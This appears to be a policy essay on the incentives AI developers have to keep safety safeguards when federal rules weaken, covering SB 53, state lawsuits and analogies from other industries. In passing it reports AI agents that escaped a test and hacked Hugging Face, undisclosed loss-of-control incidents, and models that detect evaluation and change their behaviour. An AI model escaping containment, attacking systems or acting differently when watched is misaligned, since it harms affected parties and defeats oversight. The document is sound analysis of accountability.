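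Green companies also had more to lose in 2024. Cosma and colleagues suggest that investors expected less government financial support for clean technology. A company that loses a subsidy becomes less valuable even if its investors still expect emission limits to return. AI safeguards don't depend on such subsidies, so the 2024 losses are only partial evidence against the reversal motive for AI developers. But anyone who cites the 2016 gain as proof that markets reward companies for staying prepared has to explain why it disappeared.

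### What investors expected deregulation to be worth

Kundu (2023), in *Impact of Regulations on Firm Value*, looked beyond climate policy and used a computer analysis of federal regulations to group 2,413 companies by the number of restrictions on their industries. In the ten trading days after the 2016 election, companies in the most regulated quarter earned abnormal returns 3.9 percentage points higher than those in the least regulated quarter. The gap was worth about $25 million to an average company in the most regulated group. Adjusting for Betfair's odds, as above, raises the gap to about 4.7 points.

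Not every heavily regulated company gained. Utilities were in the most regulated group, but their shares did worse than expected. Within that group, companies in markets with few competitors did worse than others. Kundu attributes this to investors expecting deregulation to let in new rivals. This supports part of David Sacks's complaint about regulatory capture, since investors seem to have thought that some rules protected established companies.

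A gain of about 4 percent could reflect either a temporary or a permanent rollback. If a company's profits stay constant and investors discount them at 7 percent a year, the next four years account for about 24 percent of its value. To make the company 3.9 percent more valuable, looser rules would have to raise yearly profits by about 16 percent if they lasted only four years, but by only 3.9 percent if they were permanent. The smaller number seems more plausible for a typical company, which suggests that many investors expected at least some of the rollback to last. This is a rough inference, because the gain also depended on what investors thought Trump would repeal.

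None of these studies shows that a company kept a safeguard. Share prices reflect what investors expect rather than what firms do, and Kundu stresses that the gain came from expected deregulation, not deregulation itself. The climate ratings mix working measures with promises, so a company could score well partly by announcing a target it later missed. To learn whether firms act on an expected reversal, we have to look at what they built, signed or stopped doing.

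### Carmakers choose between California and Washington

In 2019, while the Trump administration was loosening federal limits on greenhouse gases from cars, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to keep cutting emissions through the 2026 model year. The limits covered every car they sold in the United States, according to the California Air Resources Board's announcement, *California and major automakers reach groundbreaking framework agreement on clean emission standards*. The board's *Framework Agreements on Clean Cars* also lists Volvo among the companies that signed final agreements in 2020.

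The contracts that the California Air Resources Board (2020) published cover a period that included the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. They also describe efforts that would continue whatever the outcome of California's lawsuits against the administration. CalMatters (2020) reported that, in return, California gave the companies an extra year and more flexibility, instead of the stricter rules that could apply if the state won in court.

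The agreement therefore worked like insurance. Suppose the federal rollback would cost a carmaker nothing, the agreement would cost it $40 million and California's original rules would cost it $100 million. On cost alone, signing makes sense if the carmaker thinks the original rules have more than a 40 percent chance of applying. The real companies may have signed for other reasons, such as plans for electric cars or a wish to sell one design nationwide. But they accepted limits that the federal government was trying to remove, which is stronger evidence of what they expected than a rise in their share prices.

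General Motors made the opposite choice and supported the administration in court over its decision to revoke California's power to set tougher limits. On November 23, 2020, about two weeks after the networks declared Biden the winner, it withdrew from the case. Transport Topics' *GM Pulls Support From Trump’s Battle With California on Emissions* quotes a letter in which chief executive Mary Barra wrote that the "ambitious electrification goals" of Biden, California and General Motors were aligned. She invited other carmakers to withdraw too.

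General Motors clearly responded to the election before Biden had changed any rule. However, it changed its legal position but, judging from the letter, not its cars. A company can leave a lawsuit in a day, but redesigning its vehicles takes years. The reversal is therefore good evidence that companies adjust their lobbying to suit the expected winner, but poor evidence that they adjust their safeguards in the same way.

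Companies that have already accepted a limit have another reason to want it to apply to their competitors. In 2022, the five carmakers went to court to defend the federal waiver that lets California set its own standards (California Governor's Office, *ICYMI*, 2022). If California had lost, rivals without agreements could have sold dirtier cars while the five were still bound by theirs through 2026.

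### Foreign bribery and late prosecution

If a suspended government policy returns, companies can also be punished for what they did during the suspension. On February 10, 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to pause new cases under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which makes it a crime for companies to bribe foreign officials. The department issued narrower enforcement guidelines that June. The statute stayed in force, and prosecutors generally have five years to bring bribery charges under it. A company that paid a bribe in March 2025 could therefore face charges until March 2030, more than a year after the next president takes office.

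The penalty *F* still applies to what companies do during the pause, although it may come late. This gives them a reason to keep their compliance programs besides the cost of rebuilding them. The legal risk alone doesn't prove that companies acted on it. Those that kept their programs may also have been thinking of foreign prosecutors, and those that cut them had little reason to announce it.

Federal law doesn't require most of AI developers' safety practices, so a later administration can't prosecute developers for dropping them. For example, a developer that cut a voluntary pathogen test in 2025 broke no federal law, and a new law could require the test only from then on. States, however, could still pursue past violations of their frontier AI laws. Keeping a law through a period of weak enforcement should therefore preserve more safeguards than repealing it and later passing an equally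 strict one.

### The midterms as a test

The November 2026 midterms made stricter AI rules more likely, and technology shares fell in response. Reuters' *Democrats' Election Win Spooks AI Investors, Hammering Stocks* (2026) reports that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 5.56 percent on November 5, its steepest drop in 19 months. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith put the losses in technology shares over the days after the vote at $2.5 trillion.

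The fall came on Thursday, two days after the election. NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) says that shares had risen on Wednesday, when investors were relieved that control of Congress was not in doubt. Extending an event study from Wednesday to Thursday would therefore have reversed its finding that investors welcomed the result.

Much of the fear concerned data centers, which AI companies need to train and run their models. Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had promised to halt new ones, and Democrats in Congress wanted both to protect households from higher electricity bills and to require independent tests of AI systems. A ban on data centers would hurt developers regardless of how careful they were about safety. So the sell-off shows that investors expected new rules to be expensive, but not that they expected this of safety tests in particular.

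A better test would compare developers that were ready for stricter safety rules with those that were not, as Ramelli and colleagues did for climate policy. Too few AI developers were publicly traded for that, and shares in Anthropic, the best-rated company in the July safety index, were not yet trading. Shares in Tesla and SpaceX fell especially sharply, and Elon Musk, who controls both, also founded xAI, which got an F in the index. But he had spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to elect Republicans, and NPR attributes part of the fall to fears that Democrats would investigate his companies.

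Of the developers' actions after the election, Anthropic's look most like a response to it, because in November the company delayed training its next model and Amodei outlined a federal law. But both he and OpenAI had been moving in this direction before the vote, so the election can't explain why they started. It may have made their proposals more specific or urgent.

Like General Motors' letter, their public positions are weak evidence, because a company that expects a law has an interest in helping to write it, whether or not it has changed its own safeguards. The delay in training is stronger evidence because Anthropic lost time by it, although the company gave other reasons for the delay.

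Developers that resisted regulation before the election would be a clearer test. If one of them now hired outside testers, restored a promise to pause or stopped funding opponents of AI laws, and no new incident or rival's launch explained the change, expecting stricter rules would be a likely cause. Lobbying reports for the last quarter of 2026, due in January, will show which bills companies lobbied on and how much they spent, but not whether any company lengthened its safety tests.

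### Why fast model generations weaken the motive

A carmaker that keeps a clean engine design while it waits for a rule to return may have to update it only once or twice. An AI developer has to adapt its filters and tests to every major new model. Let *a* be the cost of adapting a safeguard to a new model, and *g* the number of new models a year. Since the average wait for the rule is 1/q years, keeping the safeguard up to date costs a × g ÷ q in total. If the possible return of the rule is the company's only reason to keep it, this is worthwhile when

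**a × g ÷ q < R**

Suppose, with invented figures, that adapting a safeguard to each new product costs $2 million, rebuilding it after dropping it costs $12 million, and the rule has a 25 percent chance of returning each year. A carmaker that redesigns its engines every four years would spend an average of $2 million on adaptation before the rule returned, so it should keep the safeguard. An AI developer that releases three major models a year would spend an average of $24 million, so it should drop it. Keeping the safeguard would make sense for the developer only if it thought the rule had more than a 50 percent chance of returning each year. Adaptation costs also vary by safeguard. Secure buildings and experienced staff need less adapting than a set of test questions, which may be too easy for the next model.

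The political calendar makes the problem worse for a company in a race. Because Trump can veto legislation, a developer might expect no binding federal law until a new president takes office in January 2029, about two years away. Suppose that dropping the safeguard saves $5 million a year and rebuilding it then would cost $12 million. A company certain that it would need the safeguard in 2029 would keep it, since two years of savings come to only $10 million. Now suppose its managers expect a 30 percent chance each year that the company will fall out of the race or that new technology will make the safeguard obsolete. The expected savings shrink to $8.5 million, because the second year's savings are less certain, but the expected rebuilding cost falls to about $5.9 million, so the company drops the safeguard even though its view of the election hasn't changed.

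Rapid progress can also bring rules back sooner. Alarm over Mythos, for example, led Trump's own officials to revive government review of new models, though in voluntary form. A developer that expects its next model to cause similar alarm has a stronger reason to keep its safeguards than one that is only waiting for the 2028 election.

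## Who else can hold a developer to its safeguards

A developer that expects no binding federal law before 2029 is still subject to California law. A developer keeps a safeguard when c < b + pF + qR, and a state that can sue keeps the expected penalty, *pF*, above zero even after the federal government has stepped back. Customers, investors and staff mainly affect the private benefit, *b*, because they can leave a careless company or refuse to fund it.

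### How SB 53 makes a framework binding

California's frontier safety law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The table summarizes the law's main duties, using the archived copy in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

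| Duty | Who has it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large developers | Yearly review; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Publish a report on each new model | All frontier developers; large ones must also summarize their risk assessments and outside evaluators' role | By the day of release |
| Send the state a summary of risks from models used inside the company | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses |
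| Report critical safety incidents to the state | All frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Always, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith |

The most important duty is to comply with the framework, because since January 2026 a company that ignores its own framework has broken the law, whereas in 2025 it would only have broken a promise. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its danger thresholds (which the company sets itself), what it does when a model passes one, and how it protects unreleased weights.

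SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. They can notice a shortened test or reduced monitoring long before any outsider could. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general or a responsible manager about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

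Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is small, at most $1 million per violation. In the earlier example of weak enforcement, a company saved $10 million a year by dropping a safeguard, but gave up $4 million in private benefits and $3 million in avoided rebuilding costs, for a net gain of $3 million. The company would have to be certain of more than three maximum fines a year to change that decision. The publicity of a lawsuit probably worries a large developer more than the fine does.

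### What a company can still change

Suppose the developer with the six-week pathogen test wants to cut it to four days. If its framework promises six weeks, cutting the test secretly is a violation. But the company can rewrite the framework, publish the new version with a justification and then legally run the shorter test. SB 53 therefore protects more against quiet lapses, like those at the coal plants, than against openly announced cuts. It may even encourage vagueness, since a company that promises only "appropriate testing" gives the attorney general little to enforce.

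Verification is also weak. SB 53 requires a large developer to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in its assessments, but the developer can comply by reporting that none did. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* compares the law with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 and which would have required annual independent audits.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defend the basic design. Companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so the law trusts them to choose their own practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check what they claim. Legislators who write detailed rules too early may lock in bad ones, and if they wait they leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules later. The argument is reasonable, but it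 depends on the checking, and Singer and colleagues acknowledge that California still has to strengthen its means of evaluating models and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. (One of the report's writers has since joined the state office that receives those incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.)

Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law gives state officials no emergency powers if they learn that a catastrophe is imminent.

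On November 18, 2026, the Governor of California's office recommended in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) that the state set baseline standards itself, so that a developer could no longer lower its legal standard by editing a document. The office also recommended requiring independent testing during training, development and deployment. Under the proposal, the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

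Legislators and the next governor would have to turn these recommendations into law. Part of the necessary system already exists because Newsom recently signed bills creating a framework for independent verification organizations and a registry of AI auditors. For a developer deciding whether to keep its outside testers, the chance of a stricter state rule is now a large part of *q*.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

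The first public dispute over SB 53 began about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. It was the first OpenAI model to receive that rating. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the safety report released with the model, states that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the threshold.

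The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, argued that under the framework, the rating also required special safeguards against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Its tests had not found that ability, though the company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it.

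OpenAI also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and saw no ambiguity. Whoever is right, the timing doesn't look good, because OpenAI announced the narrower reading alongside the model that depended on it. SB 53 lets a company narrow its own rule if it publishes the new version and a reason, and OpenAI's announcement comes close to a revision without those steps.

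The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and no public finding about the release is known. The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's models, which had reportedly worked on their own for days, escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, quotes the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, asking where the safeguards were now that the models clearly had long-range autonomy. His question is fair for the July models, but it doesn't settle whether GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February.

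In September the Midas Project made a simpler accusation, which Nolan and Forlini describe in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026). In May, OpenAI had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to satisfy the law. In it, OpenAI promised to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three for each of four dangers, including loss of control. The reports on GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers. OpenAI answered that it was "confident" in its compliance and that the Preparedness Framework, which it had used to assess those models, remained the foundation of its approach. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control.

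Anyone can check the September accusation by looking for the tiers, whereas the February one depends on how one interprets a sentence and measures autonomy. A company's own standard can therefore be enforceable if it is specific enough, which may lead companies to write less specific standards in future.

### A lawsuit built on older laws

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face hack. Pho (2026) writes in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state considered the incident below the reporting threshold. Three of the law's four kinds of critical incident involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. In August, OpenAI asked California to close this gap, as Constantin reported.

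On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes claims under general laws against unfair competition and public nuisances, which apply to any business in the state and don't depend on how SB 53 defines an incident.

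The complaint alleges that about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has tested these allegations yet. If the numbers are right, outsiders knew about no more than a third of the incidents, and investigators learned about the rest within months. California Attorney General Bonta's office had served a subpoena on September 30. In its announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the office also said it was monitoring the whole AI industry's compliance with state law.

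In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. The spokesperson also pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that followed the incident. OpenAI had announced better-isolated test environments and more monitoring in August, before the suit, so the suit can't have caused those changes, although the prospect of one may have.

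The fines here are even smaller than under SB 53, at $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the fines would total $400,000. It might instead count the number of customers misled, for example. But the attorney general also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and a judge to order changes in how it operates, and either could cost far more.

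California Attorney General Bonta had already used charity law when OpenAI's nonprofit parent reorganized the business in 2025. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists a promise that "safety will be prioritized" among the concessions he won. A year later, *OpenAI Report Card* argued that OpenAI had met the terms on board membership without honoring their purpose. Only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors were not also on the company's board, and the second, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second. A regulator has the most leverage while a company still needs its approval, and OpenAI got that approval in October 2025.

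### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York and Illinois have followed California's approach. All three states' laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and Singer and colleagues credit California's SB 53 with inspiring the other two. The details differ. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025, she announced a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's 15 days, and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

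Similar laws in several states make enforcement less dependent on one attorney general. Suppose each of three states has a 20 percent chance of pursuing conduct that breaks all three laws. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. The true figure would be lower because officials share information and read the same news, so their decisions won't be independent.

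The European Union can impose much larger penalties. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required any company that sells a frontier model there to adopt something like the Preparedness Framework, as Nolan notes in her July article. Companies can show that they comply with this part of the Act by following the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

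Under the Act, the European Commission's power to fine these developers was due to begin in August 2026. The delay that EU legislators agreed to in 2026 concerns a different part of the Act, on high-risk uses. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is $300 million, 300 times California's limit for one violation. But even a large fine deters little if companies doubt that the Commission will impose it, and the Commission has had this power for only four months.

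How much European law protects people elsewhere depends on the safeguard. A developer could run weaker misuse filters for American users than for European ones. But securing a model's weights protects everyone, and the results of testing it for pathogen risks apply everywhere. A developer may also find one standard simpler, like the carmakers that accepted California's limits nationwide. However, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, found that governments still disagree on key definitions and on whom the rules should cover.

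### What federal preemption would remove

SB 53 "shall not apply to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that this second exception could matter in practice.

How much would disappear depends on how Congress words the law. The June House draft targeted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. That phrase would probably cover the duty to publish and follow a framework in all three states. It would be harder to apply to laws on unfair competition, public nuisances or defective products, which cover every industry, so California's suit against OpenAI might survive. A broader ban could end that suit too. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose preemption and defend their power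 to use existing laws against AI risks (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025).

If the frontier laws fell but general laws remained, a developer could stop publishing its risk assessments. Publishing false ones would still be risky, because a state could treat them as deceptive advertising. General laws can punish a company for lying about a test or for the damage after an accident, but they don't require it to write down in advance what it will test. Without that document, an attorney general would often have nothing to compare the company's conduct with.

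### Inspections and press releases at ordinary workplaces

California's proposal for independent testing assumes that outside checks change what companies do. Workplace safety offers unusually good evidence on this because officials have chosen some inspections at random. Inspectors otherwise go where accidents have happened, which makes inspected firms look dangerous. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected California workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

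Levine (2012) told a House committee that the inspected workplaces went on to have 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no loss of jobs, sales or creditworthiness. Both groups of workplaces had the same safety rules, so the inspections caused the difference. This counts against the paperwork view, at least for hazards that an inspector can recognize, such as a missing machine guard. Evaluators of AI models, by contrast, still disagree about what an adequate pathogen test would be.

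Publicity may achieve more than inspection for much less money. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, began issuing press releases about serious violators. According to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*, OSHA issued a release when a fine reached $40,000 and sent it to local media and trade publications. A factory fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but only the first would have prompted a press release. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used this cutoff to study how other employers reacted.

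Other workplaces near the violator and in the same industry improved their compliance substantially and had fewer injuries. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of a single press release. He found evidence that employers acted to avoid costly responses from their workers, such as organizing or leaving. Weaker unions and the decline of local news could reduce the effect, according to an article from the American Economic Association.

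OSHA later gave up some of this publicity. ENR, a construction trade publication, reported in April 2017 that the agency had announced no investigations of construction companies or fines against them since President Trump took office in January. OSHA's releases in those months promoted workshops and industry partnerships. If Johnson's estimate applied to every release, losing ten would weaken compliance as much as losing 2,100 inspections. This extrapolation may overstate the effect, because the tenth release in a region may well frighten employers less than the first.

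OSHA has also inspected less in Trump's second term. Mondaq's *Fewer OSHA Inspections Causing Alarm* quotes a letter in which senators said that OSHA did 20 percent fewer inspections from April to September 2025 than a year earlier, and found 42 percent fewer willful violations. By those figures, willful violations per inspection fell by more than a quarter. It seems more likely that inspectors became more lenient or visited different workplaces than that employers became more careful. OSHA still names some violators, and its *News Releases* for July and August 2026 include a proposed fine of $496,000 for a brick manufacturer. The inspection and violation counts don't show whether injuries rose.

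SB 53 makes poor use of publicity compared with OSHA. The law exempts incident reports from California's public records act, and the yearly summaries that the state must publish from January 2027 will be anonymous. This secrecy has some merit, since a detailed report could help attackers and companies may report more candidly in private. But OSHA's releases worked by naming a company that its neighbors knew. An anonymous total of critical incidents gives a developer's staff and customers no reason to complain to it. Bonta's lawsuit names a specific developer, and it could push others to isolate their tests better.

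### Customers, investors, insurers and staff

Private plaintiffs have also started to sue. On November 12, a coalition of advocacy groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Most other pressure from courts has concerned harm to identifiable people. Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, in a complaint that treats ChatGPT as a defective product and cites a mass shooting and failures to protect children, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. By mid-November, at least eight states had sued over claims that the chatbot hurt children or gave adults dangerous advice.

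Cases like these give developers a strong reason to keep filters and protections for minors. They give less reason to keep tests meant to prevent rare disasters, because a plaintiff normally needs an injury, and nobody has been injured because a company skipped a pathogen test. A court could still order compensation after a disaster, but the sum might exceed everything the company owns. Shareholders would then lose no more in the worst disasters than in one just large enough to bankrupt the company.

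Business customers, such as the Salesforce clients who favored Anthropic, also push mainly for safeguards that protect themselves. The Hugging Face hack shows how their interests can differ from everyone else's. The intruders accessed five datasets belonging to Hugging Face's customers, while OpenAI said its customers' data and service were unaffected. OpenAI's customers therefore had less reason to punish it than other businesses did.

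Investors care about anything that could reduce profits, which now includes lawsuits. Florida filed its case weeks before OpenAI's planned stock market listing, and a company going public has to describe its legal risks to buyers. Shareholders can also sue a listed developer that misleads investors about its safeguards, and their claims can be far larger than California's fines. But investors could gain from a faster release, although Anthropic's shares rose when it delayed training.

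An insurer could in principle hold an AI developer to its safeguards by charging it more if it cuts its safety tests. The insurer would need the right to inspect those tests and some basis for setting a price. Insurers price car accident coverage from millions of past claims, but no such record exists for AI-assisted pandemics. An insurer can also exclude that kind of damage from the policy, which leaves it no financial reason to check the tests.

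Employees are better placed than any of these groups to enforce the safeguards that outsiders can't see. They addressed their July letter on pacing AI to the government rather than to their managers. But Johnson found that employers feared their workers' reactions, which gives some reason to think such pressure could work inside a company too. Staff who own shares may hesitate to apply it, and those who complain about a delayed safety test have to keep working with colleagues who want to ship the model.

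Starting in January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymized information each year about reports from employees protected by SB 53. A low number of reports could mean either that developers are keeping their safeguards or that employees aren't reporting problems.

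## What makes a safety commitment last

Anthropic's pledge to pause lasted 29 months, from September 2023 to February 2026. The weapons filters it built under the same policy are still running, partly because they already worked and the company could afford them. How a company words a commitment and what it ties the commitment to may also affect how long it lasts.

Six features could make a safety commitment harder to drop. Two of them, wording that outsiders can check and an enforcer other than the firm, raise *p*, the chance of a penalty in the condition for keeping a safeguard, c < b + pF + qR. A third, adoption by rivals (or terms that depend on them), lowers *c*, because a company loses fewer sales to competitors that bear the same cost. The other three make it slower or more expensive to change course: a high cost of reversal, an expensive amendment procedure, and a place in contracts,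 products or corporate structure.

### Wording that outsiders can check

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on matters such as testing, security and watermarks. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues. Trump's repeal of Biden's testing order did not cancel them.

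*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on each indicator, using only what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their coauthors.

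The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent. The seven original signatories averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that joined in September.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, but its company scores match only the lower figure. Companies averaged 34 percent on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared nonpublic safety information with the government. The best result, 92 percent for watermarking, is misleading because companies that made no audio or image models passed automatically.

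These scores measure what companies disclosed, not the share of promises they kept. A company with excellent security might publish nothing about it, partly to avoid helping thieves. The scores also include things companies would have done anyway. For example, all 16 described what their models could do, which helps sell the models.

The study is better evidence about the wording of commitments. In one commitment, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and it is hard to say what would break that promise. Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment name a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.

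One of Anthropic's roadmap goals, to match its outside bounty hunters at finding ways around its weapons filters, comes close to this. The goal had a target date of January 1, 2027, so a reader could have asked for the result then. However, Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal.

Precise wording achieves little if nobody checks whether a commitment was kept. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited Accountability and Awareness of Corporate Emissions Target Outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies whose targets for cutting greenhouse gases ended in 2020. Nine percent missed their targets, and another 31 percent stopped reporting on them. The targets had numbers and deadlines, which made failure easy to see, yet companies that failed faced no detectable reaction from investors, the media or environmental rating firms. Announcing the targets had earned them better press and higher ratings.

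A precise safety promise is only as reliable as the test it depends on, and AI models are hard to test. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) notes that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behavior. He argues that even full access to a model's weights and training records doesn't solve this problem. A company could therefore keep a promise to pause at a certain test score and still have a model more dangerous than its score suggests.

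### An enforcer outside the firm

The chemical industry tried self-regulation without an enforcer. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the main American trade association created Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that its members had to adopt. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies, using records of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996, and found that members improved more slowly than nonmembers.

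This is evidence against the idea that shared codes and peer pressure are enough, though it doesn't prove that joining made companies worse, since members and nonmembers differed in other ways. A company could benefit from the program's reputation while leaving the expensive work to others, and the program had no explicit penalties to prevent this.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had committed to police their own compliance, and these facilities were more likely to keep that commitment when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor compliance record.

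Inspection and self-regulation therefore seem to work best together. A government that cuts inspections because companies have promised to police themselves may remove their reason for keeping the promise. Maxwell and colleagues theorize that companies volunteer safeguards to head off a law. Given the result about threats, companies may be least likely to carry out commitments made for that reason.

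Rost's definition of accountability helps separate real enforcement from publicity. It requires that outsiders can observe what the company does, that a competent body can demand an explanation, and that the same body can impose consequences. Rost gives the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of medical AI his top rating because the agency reviews evidence before sale and can order recalls or withdraw its authorization. These ratings are one analyst's judgment.

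Nobody had the job of monitoring the White House commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) provides for an outside review about once a year, but only of whether the company followed its main procedures. The reviewer doesn't judge whether the models were safe and can't impose a penalty. California can now sue a developer that ignores its own published framework, though the consequences are small.

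### What it costs to go back

A commitment should last longer if breaking it hurts the company immediately. Employers kept the raises they had given to prepare for the overtime rule, even after the rule was blocked, and most large banks kept their lower overdraft fees, probably because employees and customers would have noticed a reversal. By contrast, hardly anyone with influence over the companies noticed when their emissions targets lapsed.

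The pause pledge falls in between. Williams and Freund argue that it increased the reputational damage from releasing a model without adequate protection. But when Anthropic dropped the pledge, it mainly lost the trust of people who follow AI safety closely. By November 2026, according to Nolan, several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. They also had other grievances, especially over the use of AI to build stronger AI. The stock market listing was still very successful.

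Reversal also has a cost for the public, because a government may need a stronger incentive to bring a safeguard back than it needed to keep it. The earlier example shows why. Its safeguard costs $10 million a year, brings in $4 million and would cost $12 million to rebuild, and the penalty for lacking it is $50 million. A company that still has the safeguard keeps it as long as the yearly chance of a penalty, *p*, is above 6 percent, partly to avoid the rebuilding cost. A company that has already dropped it can't avoid that cost. It must pay the $12 million either now or when a stricter rule arrives, so it rebuilds early only if

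10 < 4 + 50p

and *p* must exceed 12 percent. Suppose a government lets the chance of a penalty fall from 20 percent to 5 percent and later raises it to 10 percent. That would have been enough to keep the safeguard in place, but it isn't enough to bring it back. Discounting widens the gap, because paying to rebuild now is worse than paying later.

Polyak and Zdyrski (2026), in *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?*, reach a similar result with a mathematical model of drug companies. In it, firms gradually adopt whichever strategy pays better. Their gain from complying is

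gain = y × (subsidy + fine − red tape) + z × public penalty − basic cost of compliance

where *y* is the share of regulators who actively inspect and *z* is the share of the public that pays attention. Regulators inspect more when many firms cheat and withdraw once about 90 percent comply, because they then catch too few offenders to justify the effort. Compliance therefore rises and falls in long cycles.

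Polyak and Zdyrski compared an industry in which 5 percent of firms started out ethical with one in which 95 percent did. The mostly unethical industry needed a somewhat larger subsidy to reach high compliance than the mostly ethical one needed to maintain it.

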